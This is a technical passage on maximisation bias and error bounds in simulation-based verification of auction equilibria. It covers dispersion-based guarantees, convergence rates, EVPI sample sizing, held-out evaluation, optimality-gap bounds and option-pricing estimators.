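Bounding the pseudo-dimension limits the simulation error but not the discretisation error. Payoffs in a first-price auction jump at the opponent's bid, so rounding a bid to the nearest grid point can turn a win into a loss. Rounding has little effect on the average simulated payoff if only a few of the simulated payoffs jump near any one bid.

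A set of N payoff functions is (w, J)-dispersed if, for every bid, at most J of them jump within a distance w of it. Balcan and colleagues illustrate dispersion with a bidder whose value is 1 and a grid of bids at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Against four opponents who bid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the highest possible average profit is 0.30, and the best bid on the grid earns 0.25. If the four bids are crowded between 0.775 and 0.85, the bidder could earn 0.15 by bidding just above them all. No bid on the grid earns a profit, because bids of 0.75 or less lose to all four opponents and a bid of 1 equals the bidder's value.

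The jumps are spread out when the opponents' bids are spread out. If the density of each opponent's bid never exceeds κ, an interval of width w contains on average at most κwN of that opponent's N simulated bids. The actual count can exceed this bound by a random amount that grows roughly with √N.

Pieroth and Sandholm point out that the relevant density is that of the bids, which depends on the strategies. Bidding half one's value maps values between 0 and 1 to bids between 0 and 0.5, which doubles the density. If a strategy bids the same amount over a range of values, as it might under a budget limit, many jumps fall on a single point. They therefore require strategies to be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that the bid changes neither too fast nor too slowly as the value rises. Bidding the square of one's value violates this condition because the bid hardly changes near zero. The condition is sufficient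 but not always necessary. Bidding one's value raised to the power 3/2 also violates it, yet the density of bids stays bounded if low values are rare enough.

### Bounds for truthful and strategic bidding

An auction is incentive compatible if no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than its true value. First-price auctions aren't, and Balcan and colleagues estimate by how much they fall short. They assume that everyone bids truthfully and look for the largest gain that a bidder with any value could make by misreporting it. If values are independent, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all n bidders,

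true gain ≤ estimated gain on the grid + 4Lw + 8J/N + 2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√((1/2N) ln(2n/δ)).

L is the steepest slope of a payoff between jumps, which is 1 in the first-price auction. The terms 4Lw and 8J/N bound the error from using a grid. When a point moves to the nearest grid point, the J payoffs that may jump change by at most 2 each and the others by at most Lw, so the average changes by at most Lw + 2J/N. The proof makes four such moves, which gives 4Lw + 8J/N. The two square roots bound the error from simulation, and one grows with the complexity of the payoffs and the other with the confidence required.

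Pieroth and Sandholm extend the result to bidders who follow any bi-Lipschitz strategy, which is what an equilibrium verifier needs. With probability at least 1 − 3δ,

true gain ≤ estimated gain on the grid + 4√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√((2/N) ln(2n/δ)) + 3D(w) + D(L_β w),

where D(x) = (1 − J(x)/N)Lx + 2J(x)/N is the cost of moving a distance x. The square roots again cover the simulation and the D terms the grid. Moving a value by w moves the bid that the strategy prescribes by up to L_β w, where L_β is the strategy's steepest slope, so one of the four moves has a different length.

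The simulation terms are twice as large as in the earlier bound. Both papers allow utilities from −1 to 1, an interval of length 2, but Balcan and colleagues use constants that correspond to an interval of length 1. A length of 1 is enough if the bidder never bids above its value, because it then never makes a loss.

Pieroth and Sandholm's bound accounts for every approximation in the procedure. They note that Bosshard and colleagues' upper bound leaves out errors from simulation and from an imperfect search for the best response.

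### Interdependent values and a retracted claim

Both theorems assume that the bidders' values are independent. Balcan and colleagues also claimed an ex ante guarantee for values that depend on each other in any way. Pieroth and Sandholm report that Balcan and colleagues retracted this claim after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out a mistake. (Sandholm is an author of both papers.) The argument left out deviations in which the bid depends on the bidder's type, but an ex ante best response is a whole strategy, which sets a bid for every type. The running auction shows how much utility can be missed by leaving out such deviations, even with independent values. The best single bid for all values is 0.25, which earns 0.125 on average, while bidding half the value earns 0.167.

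When signals are related, the program can use only simulations in which the bidder's own signal was similar. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore pool the simulations in each signal cell and treat one bid as best for every signal in that cell.

The loss from pooling depends on the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two signals in the cell give to the same event. Using one bid for the whole cell loses at most 2τ, although the combined theorem counts τ only once. Smaller cells reduce τ but leave fewer simulations in each. The table shows this trade-off for a million simulations, two bidders, δ = 0.05 and d = 2, when signals run from 0 to 1 and τ equals the width of the cell. It leaves out the grid terms and a further 0.006 for the baseline.

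| Cells | Simulations per cell | Simulation term | Pooling cost 2τ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.054 | 0.200 | 0.254 |
| 30 | 33,333 | 0.092 | 0.067 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.164 | 0.020 | 0.184 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.485 | 0.002 | 0.487 |

The theorem averages these errors over the cells and caps each at 1, so a few cells with large errors don't make the bound useless. But τ can be hard to compute, and by definition it also covers the bidder's own value. This works for an oil company whose test result leaves the field's value uncertain. If a signal reveals the bidder's value exactly, any two signals imply different values, so τ is 1 however small the cell and the bound is uninformative.

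### How tight the bounds are

The following table applies Pieroth and Sandholm's bound for independent values to the equilibrium of the running auction, with a million simulated opponents and δ = 0.05.

| Part of the bound | Size |
|---|---|
| Simulation, complexity term (d = 2) | 0.030 |
| Simulation, confidence term | 0.006 |
| Grid terms, w = 1/64 | 0.415 |
| Grid terms, infinitely fine grid | 0.144 |

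The simulation terms alone come to 0.036, about 120 times the loss of 0.0003 that the previous section's asymptotic verifier estimated for this auction. Reducing them to 0.0003 would take about 23 billion simulated opponents. With w = 1/64, the whole bound is 0.45, while no bidder in this auction can expect to earn more than 0.5.

A finer grid helps only up to a point, because the dispersion guarantee must allow for about 18,000 of the million simulated bids falling close together by chance, and it counts each one four times as a full jump. Unlike the finer signal cells in earlier examples, a finer grid does no harm here, because the simulation terms already cover every value and bid.

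Much of the slack comes from the theorem's generality. In this auction, the estimated utility of bid b at value v is (v − b) times the share of simulated opponents who bid less than b, so the only source of error is that share. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a million simulations put the share within 0.0015 of its true value for all bids at once, with the same allowance for two bidders. The error in every estimated gain is then at most 0.003, a twelfth of 0.036. This calculation relies on the rules of this one auction, whereas the theorem requires only d and J and also applies to auctions of several items.

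For auctions in which bidders can bid on bundles, however, the general bounds become impractically large, because the allowance for jumps grows with (n + 1)²ˡ for n bidders and l items. With two bidders and ten items, and ignoring constants and logarithms, J falls below N only after about 10²⁰ simulations. Pieroth and Sandholm call this exponential growth the main limitation of their results and suggest looking for auctions with more structure, such as those where the items are substitutes.

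The bounds are much more useful for showing that a profile is far from equilibrium. Suppose both bidders in the running auction example bid their full value. A bidder with value 1 then earns nothing, but could earn 0.25 by bidding 0.5. Searching a grid can only lower the estimated gain, so a lower limit on the true gain needs only the simulation terms. With a million simulations and an estimate near 0.25, the true gain must be at least about 0.21. About 20,000 simulations would be enough to show that the profile is not an equilibrium.

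These guarantees also remain valid after a search. Because the simulation terms hold for all values and bids simultaneously, a program can use the simulated opponents to choose a player's bids and then apply the bound to those same bids. Balcan and colleagues' version holds simultaneously for a class of auction rules, so a designer can compare many rules on one sample and pick the one with the smallest estimated gain.

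## How fast larger samples remove the bias

The guarantees in the previous section must hold for every distribution of payoffs, and their simulation terms shrink roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, or the number in each signal cell if a program divides them among cells. The average bias often shrinks faster. Its rate depends on how many actions are nearly as good as the best one and on how smoothly payoffs change from one action to the next.

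### The expected maximum never rises

Extra simulations cannot increase the bias on average. Norkin, Pflug and Ruszczynski (1996), in *A Branch and Bound Method for Stochastic Global Optimization*, and Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved this independently. Both papers minimise costs, so their downward bias corresponds to the upward bias here.

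Take N + 1 simulated plays and leave out each one in turn, which gives N + 1 smaller samples of N plays. For any fixed action, the average payoff over the full sample equals the average of its payoffs over the smaller samples, because every play is missing from exactly one of them. The full sample has to settle on a single action, while each smaller sample can pick its own favourite. So

maximum on the full sample ≤ average of the maxima on the N + 1 smaller samples.

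Each smaller sample is an ordinary sample of N plays. Taking expectations gives

E[maximum with N + 1 plays] ≤ E[maximum with N plays].

The theorem assumes a fixed set of options, so it does not apply if an analyst adds signal cells or bids along with the extra simulations.

### Several options tied for best

When K options are equally good, the bias is the standard error σ/√N times a constant that depends on K. More simulations shrink all the errors in proportion but don't change each option's chance of having the highest estimate, so the bias falls as 1/√N. With ten tied bids and σ = 0.2, the bias is 0.031 at 100 simulations and 0.0031 at 10,000.

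Kleywegt and Shapiro, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, show that in a finite set, only the options truly tied for best affect the estimated maximum as the sample size N grows to infinity. Shapiro (2008), in *Some recent developments in stochastic programming*, shows that √N times the bias tends to the expected maximum of mean-zero normal variables, one for each tied option. With a single best option, that expectation is zero, so the bias shrinks faster than 1/√N.

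### A finite set with a clear winner

Suppose the best option's expected payoff exceeds the next best by Δ, and the difference between two options' payoffs in a single play has standard deviation σ. Averaging over N plays reduces the noise in the comparison to σ/√N, so the gap is Δ√N/σ times as large as the noise. A normal error large enough to reverse the gap has a probability of roughly exp(−NΔ²/2σ²), so both the chance of a wrong choice and the bias fall exponentially with N.

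Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 compares bids of 0.40 and 0.45 against common opponents. The gap in expected utility, Δ, is 0.005, and the standard deviation of the difference in simulated utility, σ, is 0.119. The two-option formula gives a bias of 0.0027 with 100 simulations, 0.00016 with 1,000 and less than 0.00000001 with 10,000. The program needs about 1,540 simulations to pick the better bid 95 per cent of the time, according to Shapiro's calculation for two options.

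Kleywegt and Shapiro prove the exponential decline for any finite set of options whose payoffs don't have very heavy tails, but they warn that nobody can calculate its speed before solving the problem. Their example, restated in terms of gains, has three options. The first returns 1, except in a rare event, with probability 1 in 1,001, when it loses 2,000. The second loses 2, except in the same event, when it returns 1,000. The third always returns 0. The first two both lose about 1 on average, so the third is best. Yet a program that runs 500 or fewer simulations never chooses it, because the first option looks best if the rare event is missing from the sample, and the second looks better than the third if the event occurs even once.

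### A smooth utility with one best action

Now let the action vary continuously, and suppose that every simulated payoff is a smooth function of it. At a distance d from the best action, the true utility is lower by about (a/2)d², where a measures the curvature. Simulation error tilts the estimated curve. Call its slope at the best action S, with mean zero and standard deviation g/√N. Relative to the estimate at the best action, the estimated utility is

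Sd − (a/2)d².

This is highest at d = S/a, where it equals S²/(2a). The average of S² is g²/N, so the bias is g²/(2aN). The tilt is squared because it determines both how far the peak moves and how much the estimate gains along the way.

We can check the bias exactly when a player guesses a random number and loses the square of the error. The best guess is the mean of the distribution, and its expected loss is σ². On a sample of N draws, the best guess is the sample mean, and its expected average loss on those draws is σ²(N − 1)/N. The bias is therefore σ²/N, which is also why statisticians divide by N − 1 when they estimate a variance.

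The random error in the highest estimate still shrinks only as 1/√N, so the bias soon becomes small by comparison. *Central Limit Theorems for Sample Average Approximations in Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) extends a result of this kind to decisions made over several stages. Under its assumptions, the gap between the in-sample optimum and the sample average under the true optimal policy shrinks faster than 1/√N. The method reuses all N draws for a stage in every state the player might be in, which a verifier that divides its plays among cells cannot do.

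### A utility that jumps

In the running auction, compare a bid of 0.40 with a bid of 0.40 + d, for a small d, against common opponents. The results differ only against opponents who bid in between, a share 2d of the total. The profit at stake is about 0.40, so the noise in the comparison is about

0.40 × √(2d/N) = 0.57√(d/N).

The higher bid reduces true utility by 2d². For small d the noise is larger than this loss, and the two are equal when d is about 0.43/N^(1/3). The search therefore strays about that far from the best bid. The estimate is too high by an amount of the same order as the loss at that distance, which is proportional to d² and so to N^(−2/3).

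*Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) develops the general theory of such problems. Magnifying the neighbourhood of the best action by N^(1/3) and the estimated curve by N^(2/3) gives a curve that converges to a random limit as N grows. In the auction, that limit is a random walk in continuous time minus a parabola. The average height of its peak implies a bias of about 0.29/N^(2/3) in large samples for a bidder with value 0.8. This is 0.0029 for 1,000 simulations, 0.0006 for 10,000 and 0.00003 for a million. The tailored guarantee in the previous section allowed for an error of 0.003 with a million simulations, which is about a hundred times the bias at that sample size.

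The faster rate depends on common random numbers, which means testing every bid against the same simulated opponents. If each bid has its own simulated opponents, the errors of neighbouring bids are unrelated however close the bids are, and a fine grid contains many near-ties. The bias then falls at about the same rate as for tied options, and a finer grid makes the bias larger.

### What the rates cost

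| Shape of the problem | Bias falls as | Simulations needed to cut the bias tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Several options tied for best | 1/√N | 100 times as many |
| Payoffs jump, one best action, common random numbers | N^(−2/3) | 32 times as many |
| Smooth payoffs, one best action | 1/N | 10 times as many |
| Finite set with a clear winner | exponentially | eventually a fixed number more |

For the bids of 0.40 and 0.45, the fixed number in the last row is less than 3,000.

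The bias in a single search can fall at several of these rates as the sample grows. For example, suppose the bidder with value 0.8 chooses from a grid of bids 1/64 apart. The best bid, 0.40, lies between the grid bids 25/64 and 26/64, whose true utilities differ by only 0.0001. With a few thousand common opponents, many grid bids could have the highest estimate, and the bias falls roughly as N^(−2/3). By 100,000, the highest estimate mainly belongs to one of these two bids, and the bias falls more like it would if they were tied. The noise drops below the gap between their utilities only after about half a million simulations, and the bias then starts to fall exponentially.

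The exponential rate therefore helps little on a fine grid. Kleywegt and Shapiro expect a larger bias in problems with many nearly optimal options, and Dentcheva and Lin (2021), in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization*, report that in their experiments the bias often shrinks slowly and can still matter in large samples. Banholzer, Fliege and Werner, in *On rates of convergence for sample average approximations*, point out that the established rates describe the error in a typical run, whereas the bias is an average over all runs, including rare bad ones. Under fairly mild conditions, they prove a rate for the average error of essentially √(ln ln N / N), which is slightly slower than the rate for ties.

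### Doubling the sample

An analyst who doesn't know which rate applies can double N and see how far the estimated gain falls. If the bias is proportional to 1/Nʳ, the bias that remains after doubling is the fall divided by 2ʳ − 1. A fall of 0.001 would then mean a remaining bias of about 0.0024 if options are tied, 0.0017 if payoffs jump and 0.001 if payoffs are smooth. A second doubling helps to identify the rate, because each fall should be 0.71, 0.63 or 0.50 times the one before in these three cases. In the running auction example, going from one opponent per value to two cuts the spurious gain from 1/8 to 1/12, a ratio of 0.67, which is close to the 0.63 expected for large samples.

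The maximum estimated utility falls on average as the sample grows, but noise can make it rise between two separate runs. The proof above suggests a steadier comparison, which is to average the maxima from the two halves of a sample and subtract the maximum from the full sample. This difference is never negative, and its expectation is exactly the bias removed by doubling the sample size.

This check is rough in tiny samples, as the verifier example with four plays shows. With one play per cell in each half, the two half-sample maxima average 0.325, and the full-sample maximum is 0.30. That fall of 0.025 suggests a remaining bias of at most about 0.06, but the best step strategy on that grid actually earns 0.155, so the full-sample estimate is 0.145 too high.

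A large fall in the estimated maximum when the sample is doubled is good evidence of bias, but an unchanged estimate is weaker evidence that the bias has gone. In Kleywegt and Shapiro's example, a program that runs 100 simulations and then another 100 misses the rare event in about four cases out of five. In those cases it reports a highest value of exactly 1 both times, although the true best value is 0. Doubling the sample also leaves the discretisation error unchanged, so it cannot reveal a loss that the grid misses.

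### Choosing sample sizes in health economics

Health economists face the same bias when they decide which research to fund. They use a computer model with many uncertain inputs to estimate each treatment's net benefit, which is its health gains converted into money minus its costs. The partial expected value of perfect information is how much better their decision would be, on average, if they first learned the true value of one input.

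The usual calculation has two loops. The outer loop draws K values of the input of interest. For each value, the inner loop draws the remaining inputs J times, averages each treatment's net benefit and records the highest average. The input corresponds to a player's signal, and the treatments correspond to the actions. As with signal cells, the bias depends on the number of draws used to compute each maximum, here J, and raising K does not reduce it.

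Oakley, Brennan and colleagues (2010), in *Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations*, devised a way to predict the bias before running the full calculation:

1. Draw 21 values of the input of interest and run the model 30 times for each, 630 runs in all.
2. At each of the 21 values, estimate the treatments' mean net benefits and the covariances between them.
3. For a proposed J, draw 10,000 sets of treatment averages from a normal distribution with those means and with the covariances divided by J.
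4. Compare the average of the highest values with the highest mean, and average this excess over the 21 input values.

The third and fourth steps need no further runs of the model, so an analyst can try many values of J in seconds. The table gives the predictions for a simple comparison of two drugs and for a published model of multiple sclerosis treatments. The first column of results is scaled so that the value of resolving all uncertainty is 100.

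| Inner sample J | Predicted bias, two drugs | Predicted bias, multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.61 | |
| 100 | 1.58 | |
| 500 | 0.25 | £456 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | £214 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | £45 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | £20 |

The correct answer for the two drugs was 15.1, so an inner sample of 10 would give an estimate roughly twice as large. Oakley and colleagues repeated the full calculation 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes and found biases close to those predicted.

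The bias falls roughly as 1/J, even though each maximum runs over a finite set, because it is averaged over the input. Only input values at which two treatments are nearly tied contribute much. With more simulations, the share of such values and the bias at those values each shrink as 1/√J, so their product shrinks as 1/J. For two treatments, the average bias is pσ²/(2J), where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between them in a single run and p is the probability density of the true gap between them, evaluated at zero.

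The multiple sclerosis model took seven seconds per run. With 10,000 draws in both loops, the calculation for one of its 128 uncertain inputs would have taken 22.2 years. Oakley and colleagues estimated that even a reasonably accurate answer needed about a million runs, or 81 days, so they switched to a fast statistical approximation of the model. Strong and Oakley later offered an alternative to the two loops in *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) describes a similar search for faster ways to estimate what a study of limited size would be worth.

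With a fixed budget of J × K runs, a larger J leaves fewer outer draws, K. If the bias is proportional to 1/J and the variance to 1/K, the mean squared error is smallest when J grows as the cube root of the budget, so most of any extra computing power goes to the outer loop. An analyst testing an equilibrium may prefer a larger J, because a bias as large as the random error would shift every repetition of the test the same way.

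The prediction method also works for an equilibrium verifier. A pilot run would supply the means and covariances of the grid actions' utilities in each signal cell, and the same normal draws would then predict the bias for any number of plays per cell. On a fine grid, several actions are nearly tied at every signal, so the bias would fall more slowly than 1/J until the sample is large enough to distinguish them.

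### Where to spend the simulations

Running the same number of simulations for every action wastes effort on clearly bad ones. Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in the mid-1990s, is a standard method in ranking and selection, the branch of simulation research on finding the best of a finite set of options. If action k has standard deviation σₖ and trails the leader by Δₖ, its number of simulations Nₖ is proportional to (σₖ/Δₖ)², so close contenders and noisy actions get the most. The leader, whose estimate enters every comparison, gets σ × √Σ(Nₖ/σₖ)² simulations, where σ is its own standard deviation and the sum runs over the other actions.

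If the bidder with value 0.8 has 1,000 simulated opponents to divide among bids of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45, the rule assigns 118 to 0.30, 535 to 0.40, which is the best bid, and 347 to 0.45. This reduces the bias from comparing 0.40 with 0.45 to 0.0016, from 0.0022 under an equal split. Testing all the bids against the same 1,000 opponents reduces it to 0.00016. Unequal allocation is therefore most useful where the program must simulate each action separately. Because the rule has a slightly different aim, it also assigns a huge share of the simulations to two bids with almost identical true utilities, although a player loses almost nothing by confusing them.

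A program can also move simulations between signal cells. If it draws the player's signal at random, a rare cell gets few plays and a large bias. It could instead choose the cell first and draw the opponents' signals conditional on it. When the bias in each cell falls as 1/√N and the noise is similar everywhere, the ex ante bias is smallest if the number of plays is proportional to the cell's probability raised to the power 2/3. A cell that is eight times rarer then gets a quarter as many plays, instead of an eighth. The program must still weight the cells by their true probabilities when it averages across them.

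This allocation lowers the ex ante bias only slightly, by about 4 per cent if ten cells share half the probability and ninety share the rest. For ex interim losses, where a rare signal counts as much as a common one, an equal number of samples in every cell is a better starting point.

### Selection effects from adaptive sampling

In practice the gaps and variances are unknown, so a program estimates them from early simulations and adjusts the allocation as it runs. The number of simulations used for each estimate then depends on the early results, which makes the estimate biased.

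If an action pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, its true value is 0. Suppose the program tries it once, and tries it again only if the first result was +1. The final average is −1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and +1 a quarter of the time. Its expected value is therefore −1/4, which is too low because only a lucky first result can be corrected by a second try.

With two such actions, the expected value of the higher average is 3/16. It would be 3/8 if the program tried each action twice whatever the first result, so giving the leaders extra simulations reduces the upward bias. If the program instead retries an action only after a result of −1, the expected value is 11/16. Adaptive sampling can therefore raise or lower the estimate. The proof that the highest estimate is never too low on average also fails under adaptive sampling, because it requires an unbiased estimate for the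 best action. A program that abandons the best deviation after a bad start can underestimate a real gain.

Doubling the sample until the estimated gain falls below ε creates the same problem. Each doubling is another chance for noise to push the estimate below ε, so a profile whose true loss is slightly above ε may pass. Fixing the sample sizes in advance avoids this, as does using a high-probability bound that divides its permitted failure probability among the planned checks.

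## Choosing on one sample and evaluating on another

Larger samples shrink the maximisation bias, but an analyst can't easily tell how much remains. Held-out evaluation removes the bias at any sample size by using one set of simulations, A, to choose an option and an independent set, B, to estimate that option's value.

### What the fresh sample estimates

Let c be the option with the highest estimate on sample A, and let H be the estimate of its utility on sample B. Once A is complete, c is a fixed option. The errors that helped it win on A have no connection with the errors on B, so if the program chose option k, the expectation of H is μₖ. Averaging over the options that the program might have chosen gives

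E[H] = Σ P(c = k) μₖ = E[μ_c] ≤ μ₁.

The first part of this proof appears in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a post that explains Smith and Winkler's paper. H is unbiased for the chosen option. The inequality holds because no option is truly better than option 1, so as an estimate of the best utility H is too low on average, by exactly the expected regret. The in-sample maximum is too high by the maximisation bias B. Together they bracket the truth:

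E[H] ≤ μ₁ ≤ E[max Xₖ].

If the in-sample maximum comes from sample A, the average distance between the two estimates is the optimizer's curse.

With two options and normal errors, the held-out estimate is too low by ΔΦ(−Δ/τ) on average, where Δ is the gap between the options' utilities and τ is the standard deviation of the noise in their comparison on sample A. When Δ = τ, the program picks the worse option about 16 per cent of the time and loses τ in utility whenever it does. The held-out estimate is therefore about 0.16τ too low on average, while the in-sample maximum is about 0.08τ too high.

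| Gap Δ | Held-out estimate too low by | In-sample maximum too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40τ |
| 0.5τ | 0.15τ | 0.20τ |
| τ | 0.16τ | 0.08τ |
| 2τ | 0.05τ | 0.01τ |

In this setting, the held-out estimate is too low by at most about 0.17τ on average. It has no bias when the options tie, which is where the in-sample maximum is most biased. But once the gap between the options exceeds about 0.6τ, the in-sample maximum has the smaller bias.

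Averaging the two estimates works well in large samples when payoffs are smooth and there is a single best action. The tilt that moves the estimated peak raises the in-sample maximum by S²/(2a) and lowers the true utility of the chosen action by the same amount, so the errors cancel. They don't cancel in the running auction example with common opponents. For a bidder with value 0.8, the in-sample maximum is about 0.29/N^(2/3) too high, while the true utility of the chosen bid is only about 0.10/N^(2/3) below the true maximum. Van Hasselt advises against simple averaging because the relative size of the two biases varies so much from problem to problem.

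The bracket also holds only on average. In a single run, noise can push both estimates to the same side of the true value, or put the held-out estimate above the in-sample maximum.

### The auction with fresh opponents

To estimate a gain from deviating, the program freezes the chosen strategy, plays it and the current strategy against the same fresh opponents, and averages the difference. In the verifier example with four plays, the chosen strategy bids 0.1 for values below 0.5 and 0.3 for values above. It appeared to earn 0.30, but against fresh opponents it earns 0.15 on average, compared with 0.167 for bidding half one's value. The apparent gain of 0.133 is therefore a loss of 0.017. About 0.012 of that loss comes from the coarse grid and 0.005 from choosing the wrong bid in the upper cell.

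In the next table, the program again draws only one or two opponents for each of the bidder's values. The opponent always bids half its value. In the first two rows the bidder also bids half its value and cannot gain by bidding differently. In the last two rows it bids its full value and so earns nothing.

| Bidder's strategy | Opponents per value | True gain | In-sample gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
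| Half its value | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.052 |
| Half its value | 2 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.033 |
| Full value | 1 | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.115 |
| Full value | 2 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.133 |

The spurious gain turns negative because the bidder would lose by switching to a strategy fitted to one or two opponents. When the real gain is large, even such a poor strategy gives the bidder most of it.

Held-out evaluation adds little computation to an equilibrium verifier's search. In a four-stage auction with 16 grid actions, the search by Pieroth and colleagues simulates about 550 billion plays from 8.4 million starting states. A frozen strategy takes one action at each stage, so evaluating it on the same number of fresh starting states needs only 8.4 million plays. But the analyst has to decide in advance what the strategy will do in cells the search never reached.

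Freezing the deviation also simplifies the statistics, because the margin of error no longer has to cover everything the program searched. When both bidders bid their full value, a bidder with value 1 could gain 0.25 by bidding 0.50 instead. The uniform bound needed a million simulations to show a gain of at least 0.21. For that one fixed bid, whose profit is either 0 or 0.50, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same lower limit with 95 per cent confidence from about 230 fresh simulations.

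### An upper limit on the loss

A held-out gain is a lower bound on the utility loss. An analyst needs an upper bound to accept a profile as an approximate equilibrium, and the upward bias of the in-sample maximum is useful for this.

Mak and colleagues built such a bound for planning problems in which a decision-maker must commit before learning prices, demand or breakdowns. They use the term "optimality gap" for how far a candidate decision falls short of the best one. A player faces the same kind of problem when the opponents' strategies are fixed. Its current strategy is the candidate decision, and its utility loss is the optimality gap.

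In terms of gains instead of costs, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the candidate.
2. Draw a batch of n simulated plays, find the best decision for that batch, and subtract the candidate's average payoff on the same plays.
3. Repeat this for about 30 independent batches.
4. Average the 30 differences and add a margin for random error, which comes from their spread.

Each difference is too high on average, so the result is an approximate upper confidence limit on the gap, and the interval runs from zero to that limit. Mak and colleagues compared this version with one that uses separate simulations for the candidate and for the best decision. They tested both on four problems, with 25 plays per batch in the first three and 1,000 in the last.

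| Problem | Upper limit, separate simulations | Upper limit, common simulations | Common limit as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning a vehicle fleet | 328 | 28 | 0.2% |
| Expanding electricity capacity | 1,329 | 243 | 0.08% |
| Running a freight fleet | 2,616 | 187 | 0.07% |
| Expanding a telecoms network | 1.09 | 0.77 | 8% |

For the vehicle fleet, separate simulations would have needed about 4,100 times as many plays to give an equally narrow interval. They also produced a negative gap, which Mak and colleagues replaced with zero.

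The candidate must not come from the batches used to test it. If a program tested a batch's best decision on that same batch, the estimated gap would be exactly zero however bad the decision was. Mak and colleagues therefore solved a separate problem to get the candidate for their common-simulation tests.

The limit is valid but can be loose. In the running auction, a bidder with value 0.8 who already bids 0.40 has no loss, yet with 1,000 common opponents per batch the average difference is about 0.003. Adding batches reduces only the random error around 0.003, while using larger batches lowers the expected difference, because the expected maximum falls as the sample grows. The 8 per cent for the telecoms network is therefore ambiguous, since it could come from a poor candidate or from bias that remained even with 1,000 plays. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan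 and Morton, 2005) reviews the method, which takes about 30 optimisations, and offers a procedure that needs less computation.

The upper bound covers only the decisions the program searched, so the analyst has to bound the discretisation error separately. The proof also requires the program to find the true maximum on each batch. A neural network that has learned to play well against the simulated opponents may not have found that maximum, so its average training score can't be used as an upper bound.

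### High and low estimates for American options

At each date when early exercise is allowed, the holder of an American option compares the payoff from exercising now with the expected value of waiting. When the value of waiting is estimated by simulation, taking the larger value causes an upward bias, which backward induction carries to earlier dates. Broadie and Glasserman (1997), in *Pricing American-style securities using simulation*, responded by computing two estimates from the same simulations, one biased high and one biased low.

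The program simulates a tree in which each stock price branches into b later prices. The high estimate uses all the branches at a node, both to decide whether to exercise and to value waiting. For the low estimate, the program sets one branch aside, uses the other b − 1 to make the decision, and uses the reserved branch to value waiting if the decision is to wait. It repeats this for each branch and averages the b results.

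Broadie, Glasserman and Jain (1997), in *Enhanced Monte Carlo Estimates for American Option Prices*, work through a tree with three branches per node. At one node the stock price is 105.67, and the option gives the right to buy at 100, so exercising now pays 5.67. The three branches lead to final payoffs of 12.66, 0 and 8.41. Their discounted average, 6.85, is more than 5.67, so it becomes the high estimate.

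| Reserved payoff | Discounted average of the other two | Decision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.66 | 4.10 | Exercise | 5.67 |
| 0 | 10.27 | Wait | 0 |
| 8.41 | 6.17 | Wait | 8.20 |

The low estimate is the average of the last column, 4.62. At this node only one exercise date remains, so a formula gives the true value, 7.20. Both estimates are too low because the three branches happened to be unfavourable. For the whole tree, the low estimate is 3.43 and the high estimate is 4.16. The program repeats this on many trees and averages the low and high estimates separately. It then forms an interval from the lower confidence limit of the low average to the upper confidence limit of the high average.

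Extra trees reduce only the random error. Reducing the two biases takes more branches per node, and with d exercise dates the work grows as b^(d−1). Broadie and colleagues therefore looked for ways to reduce bias without adding branches. One way is to generate the branches in pairs, matching each rise in the stock price with a fall. For the low estimate, both branches of a pair must then be set aside together, so that the branches used to make the decision stay independent of those used to value it.

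### Swapping the two samples

Choosing on A and evaluating on B uses each simulation for only one purpose. In the two-option example with Δ = τ, if the program splits its simulations in half instead of drawing new ones, the noise in the choice rises to √2 τ. The program then picks the worse option 24 per cent of the time instead of 16, and the held-out estimate is 0.24τ too low. The estimate also becomes noisier, since it uses only half the simulations.

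Repeating the procedure with the halves swapped and averaging the two results makes the estimate less variable but leaves its bias unchanged, because each direction is 0.24τ too low on average. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) calls the one-way version the double estimator and the averaged version two-fold cross-validation. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning, the alternative method in the roulette experiment, also separates choice from valuation.

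With K > 2 parts, standard K-fold cross-validation chooses on K − 1 of them, evaluates on the remaining one, and repeats this for every part. Van Hasselt also studied the reverse, choosing on one part and evaluating on the other K − 1, which makes worse choices but gives a less variable estimate. He proved that both versions underestimate the highest true utility on average, unless only options with that utility can be chosen. For two options with independent errors of any distribution, the shortfall is at most half the noise in the comparison.

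His simulation of internet advertising shows how much the best method depends on the problem. He divided 300,000 visitors equally among a number of ads with true click rates between 2 and 5 per cent, and estimated the highest click rate.

- With 30 ads, each had 10,000 visitors and the in-sample maximum was the most accurate method. Even the cross-validation estimate with the least bias had a larger bias.
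- With 3,000 ads, each had 100 visitors and the in-sample maximum was the least accurate.
- Choosing on a single visitor per ad and evaluating on the rest gave an error of about 1.3 percentage points in both cases, which made it by far the worst method for 30 ads and nearly the best for 3,000.

The error is constant because an ad that gets a click from its only visitor is just slightly better than average, with an expected click rate of about 3.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the best ad.

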